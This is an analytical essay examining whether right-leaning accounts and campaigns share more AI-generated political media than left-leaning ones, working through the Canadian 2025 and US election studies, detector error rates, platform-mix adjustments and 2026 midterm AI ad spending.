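# Partisan differences in sharing AI-generated political media, and what causes them

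## What is being compared when one side is said to share more

Synthetic media are images, video or audio made or substantially altered with AI. They became common in political communication in the mid-2020s, and researchers soon began to count who was posting them. Several of these counts were higher for the right. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) flagged as AI-generated 9.2% of the images that right-leaning accounts posted in the week of the federal election, against 3.9% for left-leaning accounts. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) identified 64 right-leaning and 24 left-leaning accounts among the most influential spreaders of AI images on X before the 2024 US election.

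One of those two findings is a rate and the other is a headcount, though they sound alike. "The right shares more" can mean several things, some of which can be true while others are false. Two images from the winter of 2025–26, one from each side, illustrate this ambiguity.

### A walker and some tears

On December 11, 2025, Keith Edwards, a Democratic political strategist, posted a picture on X of President Trump using a walker. The caption said "an image has leaked", supposedly from just after Trump signed an executive order barring states from regulating AI. The fact-checking site Snopes, in *Don't fall for photo showing Trump using walker* (2025), found that the image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools embed in the pixels. Many readers had asked Snopes whether the picture was real. Other people took it as a joke. Snopes asked Edwards whether he meant it as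 one but had not received a reply. Duke (2025), in *Image Showing President Trump Using Walker Is NOT Real*, thought the post might be satire, given its timing. The news site Blavity reported that the post had about 11 million views.

Six weeks later federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in Minnesota. At 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression is neutral. At 10:54 the White House's official account posted a version in which she is weeping. *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an Associated Press fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, notes that the badge behind her and the light through the curtain are the same in both, so the second image is an altered copy of the first.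 Her husband filmed more than seven minutes of the arrest, and *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that she never appears to cry in the video. The White House post did not disclose the change, and a White House spokesman responded to criticism by saying, "The memes will continue." The post had roughly 2.5 million views by that afternoon, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

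From here on, "deepfake" means synthetic media that shows a real person or event in a way that did not happen. The walker picture clearly fits this definition. The arrest photograph fits only if someone used AI to alter it, which is hard to establish. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google's own detector first identified the image as altered with Google AI, then classified it as authentic in a later test, and that Google could not explain the discrepancy. The forensics expert Hany Farid told CBS News, in *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, that AI was the likely tool. If someone used an ordinary photo editor instead, the picture is just as false but would not count as synthetic media.

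Some researchers also use "deepfake" more broadly. Livernoche and colleagues apply it to any AI-generated image, including artwork with no political content, and they acknowledge that many of the "non-political" items their detector flagged are simple logo edits or overlays. Forgeries such as a fake arrest photo therefore make up only a small part of the "deepfakes" in their headline figure.

### Making, posting, resharing, believing

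People use "sharing" loosely for several acts, and then slide from the act to a conclusion about belief.

Edwards posted the walker image, but it is unknown whether he made it, according to the AI Incident Database entry *Reported Viral AI-Generated Photo Purportedly Shows Donald Trump Using a Walker*. The Intercept's image searches found no copy of the arrest photograph older than the White House's post, which suggests, but does not prove, that someone there made it. Vice President JD Vance then reposted it. A study that excludes retweets, as Livernoche and colleagues' did, would count a post like the White House's but miss a repost like Vance's.

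Trump's own feed mixes these acts. *The AI president* (Tuquero, 2025) reported a PolitiFact count of 36 posts using AI on his Truth Social account from his inauguration in January 2025 to late October. Some were reposts from other accounts, and for others nobody could say who had created the material. Trump said he had nothing to do with an image of himself dressed as the pope and that "somebody did it in fun." That may well be true. A tally of posts is the same whoever made the images, but their origin matters in determining whether the right *produces* more of this material or only passes more of it on.

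Counts of shared posts don't show whether people believe what they share. After immigration officers shot two people in Minneapolis in January 2026, AI videos of people defying such officers spread. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Trump's use of AI images pushes new boundaries*, that opponents of the immigration agency might be watching the videos as "fan fiction" or might be hoping they were real. Either kind of viewer could repost them, so a difference in how much each side shares doesn't establish that one side is more gullible.

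### Volume, rate, deception, reach

The crudest measure is the total number of AI items each side posted, which mostly reflects who is on the platform. On Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, left-leaning accounts in the Canadian data posted about fourteen times as many AI images as right-leaning ones because they posted about twelve times as many images overall. Chen and colleagues' counts of 64 and 24 have the same weakness, since we can't tell whether 64 is a lot without knowing how many right-leaning and left-leaning accounts there were.

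Dividing by everything each side posts fixes this. The rate ratio is

**R = (AI items ÷ all items on the right) / (AI items ÷ all items on the left)**

An R of 1 means no partisan gap, and an R of 2 means that an item from the right is twice as likely to be AI-generated as an item from the left. The Canadian figures of 9.2% and 3.9% give an R of about 2.4. R doesn't measure how common AI-generated items are. Shares of 2% and 1% give the same R as shares of 40% and 20%, though moderating them would be very different. R also depends on which items are counted in the denominator. Livernoche and colleagues collected only posts with an image attached, so their R applies only to image posts.

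Rates per item and rates per person can also differ greatly. Suppose one side has 100 accounts. Ninety-nine of them post ten images each, none made with AI, and the last one posts 1,000 images, half of them AI-generated. Then about 25% of that side's images are AI-generated, but 99% of its members have never posted one. Chen and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in the US data, where 10% of the accounts that shared any AI images were responsible for 80% of them. Accounts responsible for such a large part of the sharing or engagement are known as superspreaders, and where they exist, a sentence beginning "conservatives share" or "liberals share" may describe only a few hundred accounts. Chen and colleagues also compute a rate for each account, dividing the number of its posts with AI content by all its posts of that type, so that one prolific account doesn't dominate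 the result.

The two sides can also differ in how much of their AI-generated content deceives. Suppose 8% of the right's images are AI-generated and a quarter of those could fool a reasonable viewer, while 4% of the left's images are AI-generated and half of those could. R is 2, but deceptive AI-generated images make up 2% of each side's images. This measure requires someone to judge what deceives, and both opening cases show why that is difficult. Edwards wrote "BREAKING" over an image that some readers laughed at. The White House called a realistic, unlabeled altered image a meme, and the misinformation researcher David Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this "certainly seems like an attempt to cast it as a joke".

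The last measure, reach, counts views rather than posts, and it can give the opposite result from the measures above. The walker post drew several times the views reported for the White House's photograph, although the two figures cover different periods, so the comparison is unreliable. The Canadian study offers stronger evidence. In it, AI images made up 7.9% of the images on X but drew 0.5% of the views. Some measures combine reach with volume. Chen and colleagues identified superspreaders using the h-index, a measure normally used to rank scientists. An account's score is the largest number *h* for which it has posted at least *h* AI items that each drew at least *h* retweets. An account with five AI posts, each retweeted a thousand times, scores 5, as does an account with a thousand AI posts of which only five drew at least five retweets. A high score therefore requires both repeated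 posting and an audience, which depends partly on other people.

### Seeing and passing on

Nobody can reshare what never reaches them. For reshared material, then,

**AI items reshared = AI items seen × chance of resharing an AI item once seen**

The first term is exposure and the second is propensity. Anything an account makes itself adds to what it reshares. The split matters because a difference in either term can produce nearly the same R, so a count of what people shared can't show which one is responsible. Suppose two people each see 10,000 images in a year and reshare one in a hundred, whether or not AI made it. If AI made 10% of the first person's feed and 5% of the second's, then 10% and 5% of what they reshare will be synthetic, and R is 2 even though their habits are identical. If instead AI made 5% of both feeds, but the first person reshares AI images at twice the usual rate,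 R is about 1.9.

The proposed causes of the partisan gap divide along this line, though not perfectly cleanly:

- **Elite cues.** When a party's leader or officials post synthetic media, followers may take it as permission to do the same. This acts on propensity, and also on exposure, since followers see the leader's posts.
- **Distrust of institutions.** People who distrust journalists, fact-checkers and universities may give less weight to their warnings that an image is fake. This acts on propensity.
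- **Humor and memes.** People may pass on an obvious fake because it is funny or insults the right target, with no thought of deceiving anyone. This too is propensity.
- **Unequal supply and exposure.** One side may have more people making the material, or feeds that show more of it, so that equally willing sharers have more to share.
- **Measurement error.** The detector, or the method that sorts accounts into left and right, may be wrong. This acts on neither term and only distorts the record of them.

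Detector errors do not always inflate the gap. A detector that misses the same fraction of AI images on both sides leaves R unchanged, while one that wrongly flags the same fraction of authentic images on both sides pulls R toward 1. Errors can inflate the gap when their rates differ by side, for instance if one side posts more authentic pictures that are heavily filtered or edited and the detector mistakes them for synthetic ones.

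Studies of ordinary misinformation have tried to separate exposure from propensity, and their results do not quite agree. Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, gave 816 public figures and organizations a falsity score based on PolitiFact's fact-checks, then scored each user's exposure by averaging the scores of those the user followed. More conservative users shared news from less trustworthy sites, but this link nearly vanished after controlling for exposure, with the coefficient on ideology going from −0.548 to −0.021. However, people choose whom to follow, and someone who likes a certain kind of claim will follow those who make it. The exposure score therefore partly reflects the propensity it was supposed to rule out, so the result does not establish that exposure alone explains the gap.

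Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2020) faced the same problem in *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*. More partisan users also tended to be deeper in echo chambers, so the two influences were hard to separate. In their regression, partisanship played the larger role on both the left and the right. Neither study concerned AI images, and neither could assign people to a feed at random. A clearer answer requires experiments that hold exposure constant by showing both sides the same items.

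### How researchers decide who is on the right

Platforms do not publish their users' politics, so every figure above rests on a guess about each account.

Some researchers estimate an account's partisanship from whom it follows. Mosleh and Rand use a simple version, scoring each Democratic politician or organization as −1 and each Republican one as +1, then averaging the scores of those a user follows. The result correlates at 0.86 with an established estimator of the same type. Their measure of exposure to falsehood is also based on whom users follow, which risks circularity, so they repeated part of the analysis with ideology estimated from the news outlets people shared, using the Associated Press as the dividing line between liberal and conservative. They again found that more extreme views went with more exposure to falsehood, and more strongly so among conservatives.

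Hashtags are easier to collect and easier to misread, since opponents use a campaign's slogan to mock it.

Profile text is a more reliable guide to affiliation where it exists. Two members of Chen and colleagues' team read the profiles of 303 superspreaders of AI text and images and agreed on how to classify 95% of them. But 40 of the 128 image superspreaders showed no clear affiliation, and people who state their politics in their profile are presumably not a random sample of people with political views.

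The newest method uses a language model to label each author's political leaning. Livernoche and colleagues gave a model each author's five most recent posts and a description of Canada's parties. The labels held up when the researchers checked 200 authors by hand. Still, five posts often contain no political clue, and about 35% of the image posts on X came from authors whom the model marked "unknown". Better models may reduce that share. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models could reliably identify a user's alignment even from talk that was not openly political. Another problem is that the posts the model reads may include the ones under study. If the model labels an author right-leaning because of a crude AI attack on a Liberal leader, the label is not independent of the outcome, and the labeling method itself produces some of the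 gap.

These methods measure different things. "Republican" refers to a party, whether by registration, by vote or by how people describe themselves in a survey, while "conservative" refers to a set of views. "Right-leaning" is usually a label produced by one of these methods. In the Canadian study it means roughly "sounds like a supporter of the Conservative Party", which is a different population from American Republicans. Edwards's career shows how party and ideology can differ. Before the walker picture, he ran communications for the Lincoln Project, a group of former Republicans who oppose Trump. A member of that group might hold conservative views on taxes and follow many Republican politicians while regularly posting anti-Trump images. A survey that asked about party would not count that person as a Republican, but a classifier based on follows might well put the same person on the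 right.

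## Counts of AI-generated images on social platforms

The fullest count comes from a study of the Canadian election by Livernoche and colleagues, which covers X, Bluesky and Reddit and reports how many images each side posted as well as how many a detector flagged. They collected 187,778 posts with images between April 24 and 29, 2025; Canadians voted on April 28. On X, they streamed posts containing election keywords such as "carney," "poilievre" and "#cdnpoli," and left out authors with fewer than 100 followers to limit spam. They ran similar searches on Bluesky and chose a set of forums on Reddit.

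The detector flagged 5.86% of all the images as AI-generated. For accounts whose politics the language model could not infer, the figure was about 5.0%. (The paper's abstract gives 8.66% for the right and 4.42% for the left, but the counts in its results add up to 9.24% and 3.87%, the figures behind the R of 2.4.) Split by platform, those counts look rather different:

| Platform | Right: images | Right: flagged | Left: images | Left: flagged | R |
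|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 51,764 | 9.70% | 27,306 | 6.45% | 1.5 |
| Bluesky | 3,096 | 1.71% | 36,903 | 1.95% | 0.9 |
| Reddit | 41 | 0% | 62 | 11.29% | too few |
| All three | 54,901 | 9.24% | 64,271 | 3.87% | 2.4 |

The combined R is higher than R on X and higher than R on Bluesky. This looks like a mistake, but it isn't one.

### Where each side posts

Right-leaning accounts posted 94% of their images on X. Left-leaning accounts posted 42% of theirs there and nearly all the rest on Bluesky. Among accounts on both sides, AI images are several times more common on X than on Bluesky. The right's total therefore comes almost entirely from the platform where AI images are more common, while the left's use of Bluesky lowers its total.

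Giving both sides the same mix of platforms removes this effect. Of all the images from accounts labeled left or right, 66.4% were on X, 33.6% on Bluesky and 0.1% on Reddit, which is too little to matter. Applying those weights to each side's own rates gives:

**Right: 0.664 × 9.70% + 0.336 × 1.71% ≈ 7.0%**

**Left: 0.664 × 6.45% + 0.336 × 1.95% ≈ 4.9%**

R falls from 2.4 to 1.4, and the gap shrinks from 5.4 percentage points to 2.1, so roughly three-fifths of the original gap reflects which platforms people post on. R is similar under other weights, at about 1.3 with the left's platform mix and about 1.5 with the right's.

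The headline ratio also depends on how many posts the researchers collected from each site. If they had collected twice as many Bluesky posts with the same composition, R would have been 2.8, without any change in Canadians' behaviour. There is no reason to think the sample matches the proportions in which Canadians use these platforms, so the rates on X alone are safer to quote than the combined ones.

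The part of the gap that the adjustment removes is harder to interpret. Left-leaning accounts on X had an AI-image rate 3.3 times that of left-leaning accounts on Bluesky, a larger difference than the one between left and right on either platform. Perhaps X itself makes people post more AI images. Livernoche and colleagues point out that image generators such as Grok are now built into platforms like X, so users can make a picture without leaving the site, and a feed full of AI images may make posting another one feel normal. A left-leaning Canadian who moved from Bluesky to X would then start posting more of them, and much of the headline gap would be due to X. Or perhaps people who like AI images prefer X and people who dislike them prefer Bluesky, in which case the adjustment removes some of the partisan difference it is supposed to measure. Settling this would require following the same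 people across platforms.

The Bluesky figures show no sign of a gap in the usual direction. But they include only 53 flagged images from the right, too few to distinguish 1.71% from 1.95%, and the right-leaning people who post on Bluesky are probably not typical of the right.

The model could not classify many accounts on X as left or right. The detector flagged 6.49% of these accounts' images, almost exactly the left's rate. The partisan gap on X therefore reflects an unusually high rate on the right rather than an unusually low one on the left. Even if all the unclassified accounts leaned right, R on X would still be about 1.3.

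These rates are all per image, so a few prolific accounts could account for much of the difference. Livernoche and colleagues found that several of the accounts with the most flagged images posted mainly attacks and conspiracy material.

### How far to trust the detectors

The Canadian team trained its own image classifier on more than five million images. The core of the training set was about three million real images and about one million synthetic ones that the researchers generated from the real images' captions. Matching the subjects this way makes it harder for a classifier to identify fakes by their subjects alone.

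They then tested it on images from the same social media data, after checking by hand which were real. The detector correctly passed 99.2% of 1,057 real images and caught 77.9% of 163 fakes. In other words, it raised about eight false alarms and missed 36 fakes. If these error rates hold for the whole collection, the share that the detector flags is

**flagged share = 0.779 × true share + 0.008 × (1 − true share)**

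and solving for the true share gives

**true share = (flagged share − 0.008) ÷ 0.771**

Correcting for the detector's errors raises the rate on X from 9.70% to about 11.5% for the right, and from 6.45% to about 7.3% for the left. Both rates rise because the AI images the detector misses far outnumber its false alarms. The right-to-left ratio, R, rises only from 1.5 to 1.6, because only false alarms affect it and they are rare. The false-positive rate (the share of authentic images wrongly flagged) is estimated from just eight false alarms, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%. Across that range, R on X stays between about 1.5 and 1.7. On Bluesky, where AI images are rare, the same estimated false-positive rate would account for about 40% of the flags on left-leaning accounts.

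This all assumes that the detector makes the same errors on both sides, which nobody has tested. For false alarms to explain the whole gap on X, the detector would have to flag about 4.3% of the right's authentic images and 0.8% of the left's. For misses to explain it, the detector would have to overlook half of the left's AI images but only 22% of the right's. Imbalances that large seem unlikely, but smaller ones seem quite possible and could make the true gap on X noticeably larger or smaller than 1.6.

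Detectors could flag edited memes as AI-generated, which would inflate the right's rate if the right posts more of them. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) warns that detectors and the benchmarks used to test them may not reflect the variety of material on social platforms. However, the logo edits and overlays that the Canadian detector flagged probably have the opposite effect, since the left's flagged images included more non-political ones. Excluding the logos might therefore lower the left's rate more than the right's and widen the gap.

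Chen and colleagues used a much simpler detector on a much larger collection of 24.7 million posts and 2.5 million images about the US election, from July through September 2024. They sent each image to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, and prompted it to answer in one word whether the image was AI-generated. This method labeled 12.33% of the images as AI-generated. Because the one-word answers include no scores or reasons, researchers cannot make the test stricter or looser, or check why an image was labeled as it was.

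In Chen and colleagues' own test, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fakes caught. The Canadian detector scored 0.85, but it was tested on images from the Canadian team's election data. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on ordinary web pictures mixed with computer-generated faces and images from forums and galleries devoted to two AI art tools. Telling those apart is easier than judging an edited picture of a candidate. GPT-4o also gave no usable answer for about 9.5% of the election images, or more than 230,000, because the images failed to download or the model returned a refusal. Some of the most inflammatory images may be among them.

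*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), a later study of US candidates, found that Republicans' AI use was only about 5% higher than Democrats' in relative terms. It also reports that a human check of GPT-4o's labels on 2,000 images from the X data found 6.5% false positives and 1.6% false negatives. How much this changes the published figure for X depends on what the 6.5% is a percentage of. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6.5% of all authentic images, the true share of AI images on X was about 6%, half the published figure. If 6.5% of the flagged images were authentic, the published figure hardly changes.

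Gueorguieva and colleagues also ran a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 of the images, half of which GPT-4o had labeled AI-generated. The two models agreed on 78.3% of them. Most of the disagreements were over images that only GPT-4o had labeled AI-generated, and the newer model rejected about a third of GPT-4o's AI labels. It may simply have a higher threshold for applying the label. Even professional fact-checkers often can't determine whether AI was involved. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 articles on suspected AI material from the fact-checking charity Full Fact and found that only 33 were unequivocal that AI was involved.

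The 12% figure is a rough estimate, and the true figure is probably around a tenth, perhaps somewhat less. An error in the overall figure would not necessarily bias a comparison between left and right, but no one has reported GPT-4o's error rates for each side separately.

### Counting accounts instead of images

Chen and colleagues' evidence about partisanship comes from 128 image superspreaders. They did not calculate a rate of AI images for each side. To identify the superspreaders, they selected 12,898 accounts that had shared at least one AI image, made at least five posts with images, and had at least one AI post retweeted. They then ranked these accounts by h-index and took the top 1%.

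Of the 88 superspreader accounts with a clear affiliation, 64 (73%) were on the right and 24 were on the left. Whether this shows a partisan gap depends on the base rate, which is the share of right-leaning accounts among all accounts that post political images on X and get retweeted. There is no gap if the base rate was also 73%, and a large one if it was 50%, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. The Canadian data can give a rough illustration of how much it could matter, though they come from another country's election. Right-leaning accounts there posted 1.9 times as many images on X as left-leaning ones. If the same imbalance held among American accounts, the superspreader ratio would shrink from 2.7 to about 1.4, close to the Canadian R on X.

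The researchers partly tested whether prominent accounts in this conversation were mostly right-leaning to begin with by repeating the procedure for AI-generated text, using a separate detector that flagged about 1.4% of posts. The text accounts came from the same platform, the same three months and the same keyword search, and the researchers selected and classified them in the same way. If prominent accounts had been mostly right-leaning, the text group should also have leaned right, but 77 superspreaders of AI text leaned right and 74 leaned left. The odds that a superspreader was on the right were 2.6 times as high for images as for text, a difference that chance would produce only about once in a thousand tries.

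Comparing the image superspreaders with the text superspreaders can't show whether the rightward lean has anything to do with AI. People on the right may post more images of every kind and people on the left more text, in which case the top spreaders of ordinary photographs would lean right too. Chen and colleagues did not classify those accounts, which are the comparison needed here. If the text detector wrongly flagged even one human-written post in a hundred, most of the posts it flagged would be false positives, and many of the "AI text superspreaders" would just be popular accounts that write in a certain way. They would then be a better stand-in for the missing base rate, because they would resemble prominent political accounts in general. *Synthetic politics* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, covers only images and also describes the superspreaders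 as more likely to lean right.

An account's h-index depends on retweets, which depend partly on what X shows people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports on 1,120 test accounts run on X during the 2024 campaign. The platform's algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning content by 22.3% for left-leaning accounts and by 24.5% for right-leaning ones. It did not amplify left-leaning content for left-leaning accounts, and it reduced that content by 17% for right-leaning ones. A right-leaning account could therefore reach a given h-index with less effort. But a general preference for right-leaning content should also have tilted the text group, which was almost even. The feed could explain the result only if it favored right-leaning *images* in particular. Some effect of this sort is conceivable, since 82.8% of the image superspreaders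 subscribed to X Premium, the platform's paid tier, which gives accounts priority in replies and searches.

Some superspreaders may be bots rather than people with political habits. Chen and colleagues ran the accounts through Botometer, which scores how automated an account looks on a scale from 0 to 1. The image superspreaders' scores clustered around roughly 0.2 and 0.6, and researchers usually treat scores above 0.5 as a sign of automation. Botometer could not score newer accounts because its data feed closed in 2023, which left only 99 of the 128 accounts with scores. The team did not break the scores down by political side. If most of the bot-like accounts were on the right, the 64 would partly measure how many automated accounts somebody was running for that side.

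In 2026, The New York Times found 304 TikTok accounts, active since January, that used AI-generated people to deliver pro-Trump messages. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reports that neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found any similar left-leaning networks. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* adds that a laboratory at Purdue University found a dozen more accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and said it saw no sign of a covert influence operation. A single operator with some software can create dozens of "right-leaning accounts," so the number of accounts is better evidence of the supply of synthetic media than of conservative users' habits.

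### Counts that use other methods and platforms

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) uses human judgments instead of an image detector to count posts with AI-generated material. The judgments come from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes on misleading posts and the platform shows a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The researchers gathered 82,076 posts that had received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. They then used a language model to identify, from the notes alone, the posts whose material the note's writer had called AI-generated. There were 6,024 of these posts, or about 7%.

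The team scored users' partisanship by Mosleh and Rand's method, on a scale from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican). Users who made the AI-generated posts averaged 0.274 and those who made the other misleading posts averaged 0.192, a small but statistically significant difference. These averages mean that about 64% of the partisan figures the first group followed were Republicans, compared with about 60% for the second.

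This study also measures something narrower than the Canadian count does. Everyone in the sample had posted something misleading, so the result compares one kind of misleading post with another and leaves out the harmless AI images that make up a large part of other counts. Drolsbach and colleagues could obtain scores for the accounts behind only 27,985 posts, about a third of the total. Only half the posts in the full collection were in English, with Japanese and Spanish next, and a score based on American politicians can't mean very much for an account in Japan. Still, the study found a gap in the same direction as the other counts on X, using a quite different way of identifying AI material. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one image detector created the gap there.

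The pattern was different on Instagram. In *The Meme Is the Message* (2026), Chang, Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI detection tool to analyze 239,526 images about the US election from April to August 2024. They sorted posts by whether the caption supported or attacked a party. AI-generated images made up 16% of posts supporting Democrats and 14% of those attacking Republicans, compared with 11% of posts supporting Republicans and 15.5% of those attacking Democrats. The exact R depends on how many posts fell into each group, but no split could make the Republican side's rate much higher than the Democratic side's.

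Differences in method may explain some of the contrast with X. Chang and colleagues classified messages rather than people, so a left-wing critic's messages about the Democratic Party could be grouped with a Republican's. Their data also end in early August, less than three weeks after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, when her supporters were making many images of her. Still, their result and the Bluesky figures suggest that a higher rate of AI images is not a fixed trait of the right. The evidence for a higher rate among ordinary right-wing accounts comes mainly from X.

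Official accounts are a separate population. In France, AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* found that parties "on the right and far right" used AI most in the 2026 municipal elections, but it included President Macron's party, Renaissance, in that group, which most people would call centrist.

### How many people saw the images

Flagged images in the Canadian data had drawn 0.5% of the views on X when Livernoche and colleagues counted views six months after the election. The average flagged image got about one-sixteenth as many views as the average unflagged one, and the pattern held for left-leaning, right-leaning and unplaced accounts. Most of the accounts that posted many AI images had small followings, while those with large followings posted few. Excluding images the researchers classed as benign or non-political, flagged images drew 0.12% of views. By the time of the count, 13.8%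 of the posts with flagged images had disappeared, against 13.0% of the others, so X had not been hiding the material by taking it down.

Drolsbach and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their data, AI-generated posts drew 40% more views on average than other misleading posts, and 12% more after controlling for topic, media type and the author's follower count. But a post usually has to attract some attention before anyone writes a note on it, let alone before enough people rate the note helpful. The accounts that posted the AI content in their sample had nearly 600,000 followers on average. The sample leaves out the AI images that hardly anyone saw, which make up most of the Canadian count.

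## Records of campaigns, parties and officials, and whether followers copy them

Political ads are easier to assign to a side than social media posts because sponsors have to identify themselves. Tracking firms also estimate what each ad cost. Identifying which ads use AI is harder, and researchers have to do it mostly by hand.

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a group of political scientists who track American election advertising, started a tally of AI-made ads during the 2026 midterms. The first version, published on May 28, listed 33 ads that had cost $19.7 million to run. Twenty of them had first aired since the start of April. The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The project updated its tally on September 4 and again in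 mid-October. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, gives the party split of the October spending.

| Date of count | AI ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | not given | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 83% | 31% |
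| October 15 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 88% | 27% |

Each party's share includes its allied groups. The remaining ads came from independent candidates and from issue groups with no clear side.

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published nine days after the election, relayed a new total from the journalism institute Poynter and put the Republican share of the ads at 90%. The new total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits Wesleyan's number for that year, so it is probably a later version of the same tally. The 90% is probably a share of the money rather than the number of ads. About 42 of the 220 ads in October were not Republican, so for Republicans to reach 90% of the ads, the total would have had to grow to about 420 in three weeks, with every new ad Republican. To reach 90% of the money, they needed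 about 95% of the $50 million added after mid-October, which is roughly their share of what the project added between September and October.

### How the trackers found the ads, and what they missed

The project's staff looked for AI ads by following news reports and notices from AdImpact, the tracking firm that supplies the spending estimates, and by searching for ads with an AI disclaimer. The coders who watch ads and record their content also flagged visuals that looked synthetic, and the team then confirmed them.

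All of these methods are most likely to find conspicuous ads. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, gave an example that was easy to spot: an ad in the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. Probably no one would notice a synthetic handshake used in place of stock footage. Franz and Travis Ridout, another director, both describe the totals as an undercount.

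The method also changed during the year. In May the coders had barely started, so the tally relied on disclaimers and press coverage, and labeled ads were bound to be overrepresented. Later the coders added ads that nobody had labeled. The drop from 48% to 27% in the last column of the table therefore doesn't show that campaigns became less willing to disclose. Unlabeled ads did have more spent on them on average. In September they made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending.

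The trackers might miss more AI-generated ads from one party than from the other, which could explain some of the partisan gap. If Democrats mostly use AI for background shots and Republicans use it to make opponents appear to say things they never said, news outlets will cover the Republican ads and the Democratic ones will go unnoticed. How much of the gap this could explain depends on how large the gap is after adjusting for each party's overall spending.

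### Did Republicans just buy more ads?

Republicans did outspend Democrats on advertising in 2026, for the first time in over a decade, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). But the margin was nowhere near large enough. Across nine of the most competitive Senate races, Republicans had spent $563 million by the end of September and Democrats $375 million, a ratio of 1.5, according to AdImpact data in Political Wire's *Democrats Get More Bang for Their Ad Buck* (2026). Over the next two weeks, the ratio was about 1.4 across all Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

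AI ads were much more lopsided. Republicans paid for 88% of the spending in October, and everyone else together paid for 12%. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a version of R, the rate ratio, in dollars:

**R ≥ (88 ÷ 12) / (563 ÷ 375) ≈ 4.9**

The true value is somewhat higher, because the 12% includes independents and issue groups. The September count puts the Democratic share of spending at 14%, which gives an R of about 4. So a dollar of Republican advertising was about four or five times as likely as a Democratic dollar to go to an AI ad. This treats the Senate races as typical of the whole election, which is a rough assumption because AI ads also ran in races for governor and the House. Still, total spending could explain the imbalance only if Republicans had outspent Democrats by more than seven to one everywhere.

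Ad prices don't explain the imbalance either. Republicans relied more on super PACs, outside groups that can raise unlimited money but have to pay market rates for airtime, while candidates are legally entitled to a station's lowest rate. In those nine Senate races, a Republican airing cost about $1,900 and a Democratic one about $1,500. If super PACs ran most of the AI ads, the dollar figures overstate how often people saw them. But price doesn't affect the number of distinct ads, where the imbalance was 81% to 12%.

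The remaining possible explanation for the gap is that the project missed a larger share of Democratic AI ads than of Republican ones. If Democrats had put the same fraction of their money into AI ads as Republicans did, they would have spent about $80 million on them by mid-October, but the project found at most $16 million. Its staff would have had to miss at least four-fifths of the Democratic spending if they missed none of the Republican spending, or at least nine-tenths if they missed half of the Republican spending. The project's method seems to me likely to produce some imbalance of this kind, but not one this large.

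The $187 million spent on AI ads was about 1.6% of the $12.06 billion that political advertisers spent over the cycle. If Republicans bought roughly half of all ads, about 3% of their spending went to AI ads.

### What campaign staff report

*The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, published by the newsletter Anchor Change in June 2026, reports a survey of 68 campaign professionals. Among them, 61% of Republicans said they used AI to generate images, video or audio, compared with 25% of Democrats. For the words and visuals of ads, 68% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats said they used AI.

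The percentages are consistent with a sample of 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats, with the rest belonging to neither party. That would mean 19 of the Republicans and 7 of the Democrats generated media with AI. If the respondents were a random sample of campaign staff, which they probably weren't, chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Several of the newsletter's other contrasts are much less certain. For example, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans worried about voter backlash, but that gap would close if two or three people had answered differently.

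Democrats and Republicans differed most clearly in their use of AI to make material for the public. Democrats did not avoid AI in general. They were slightly more likely than Republicans to use it for research (68% to 58%), and more of them thought it would be essential to staying competitive within two election cycles (86% to 65%).

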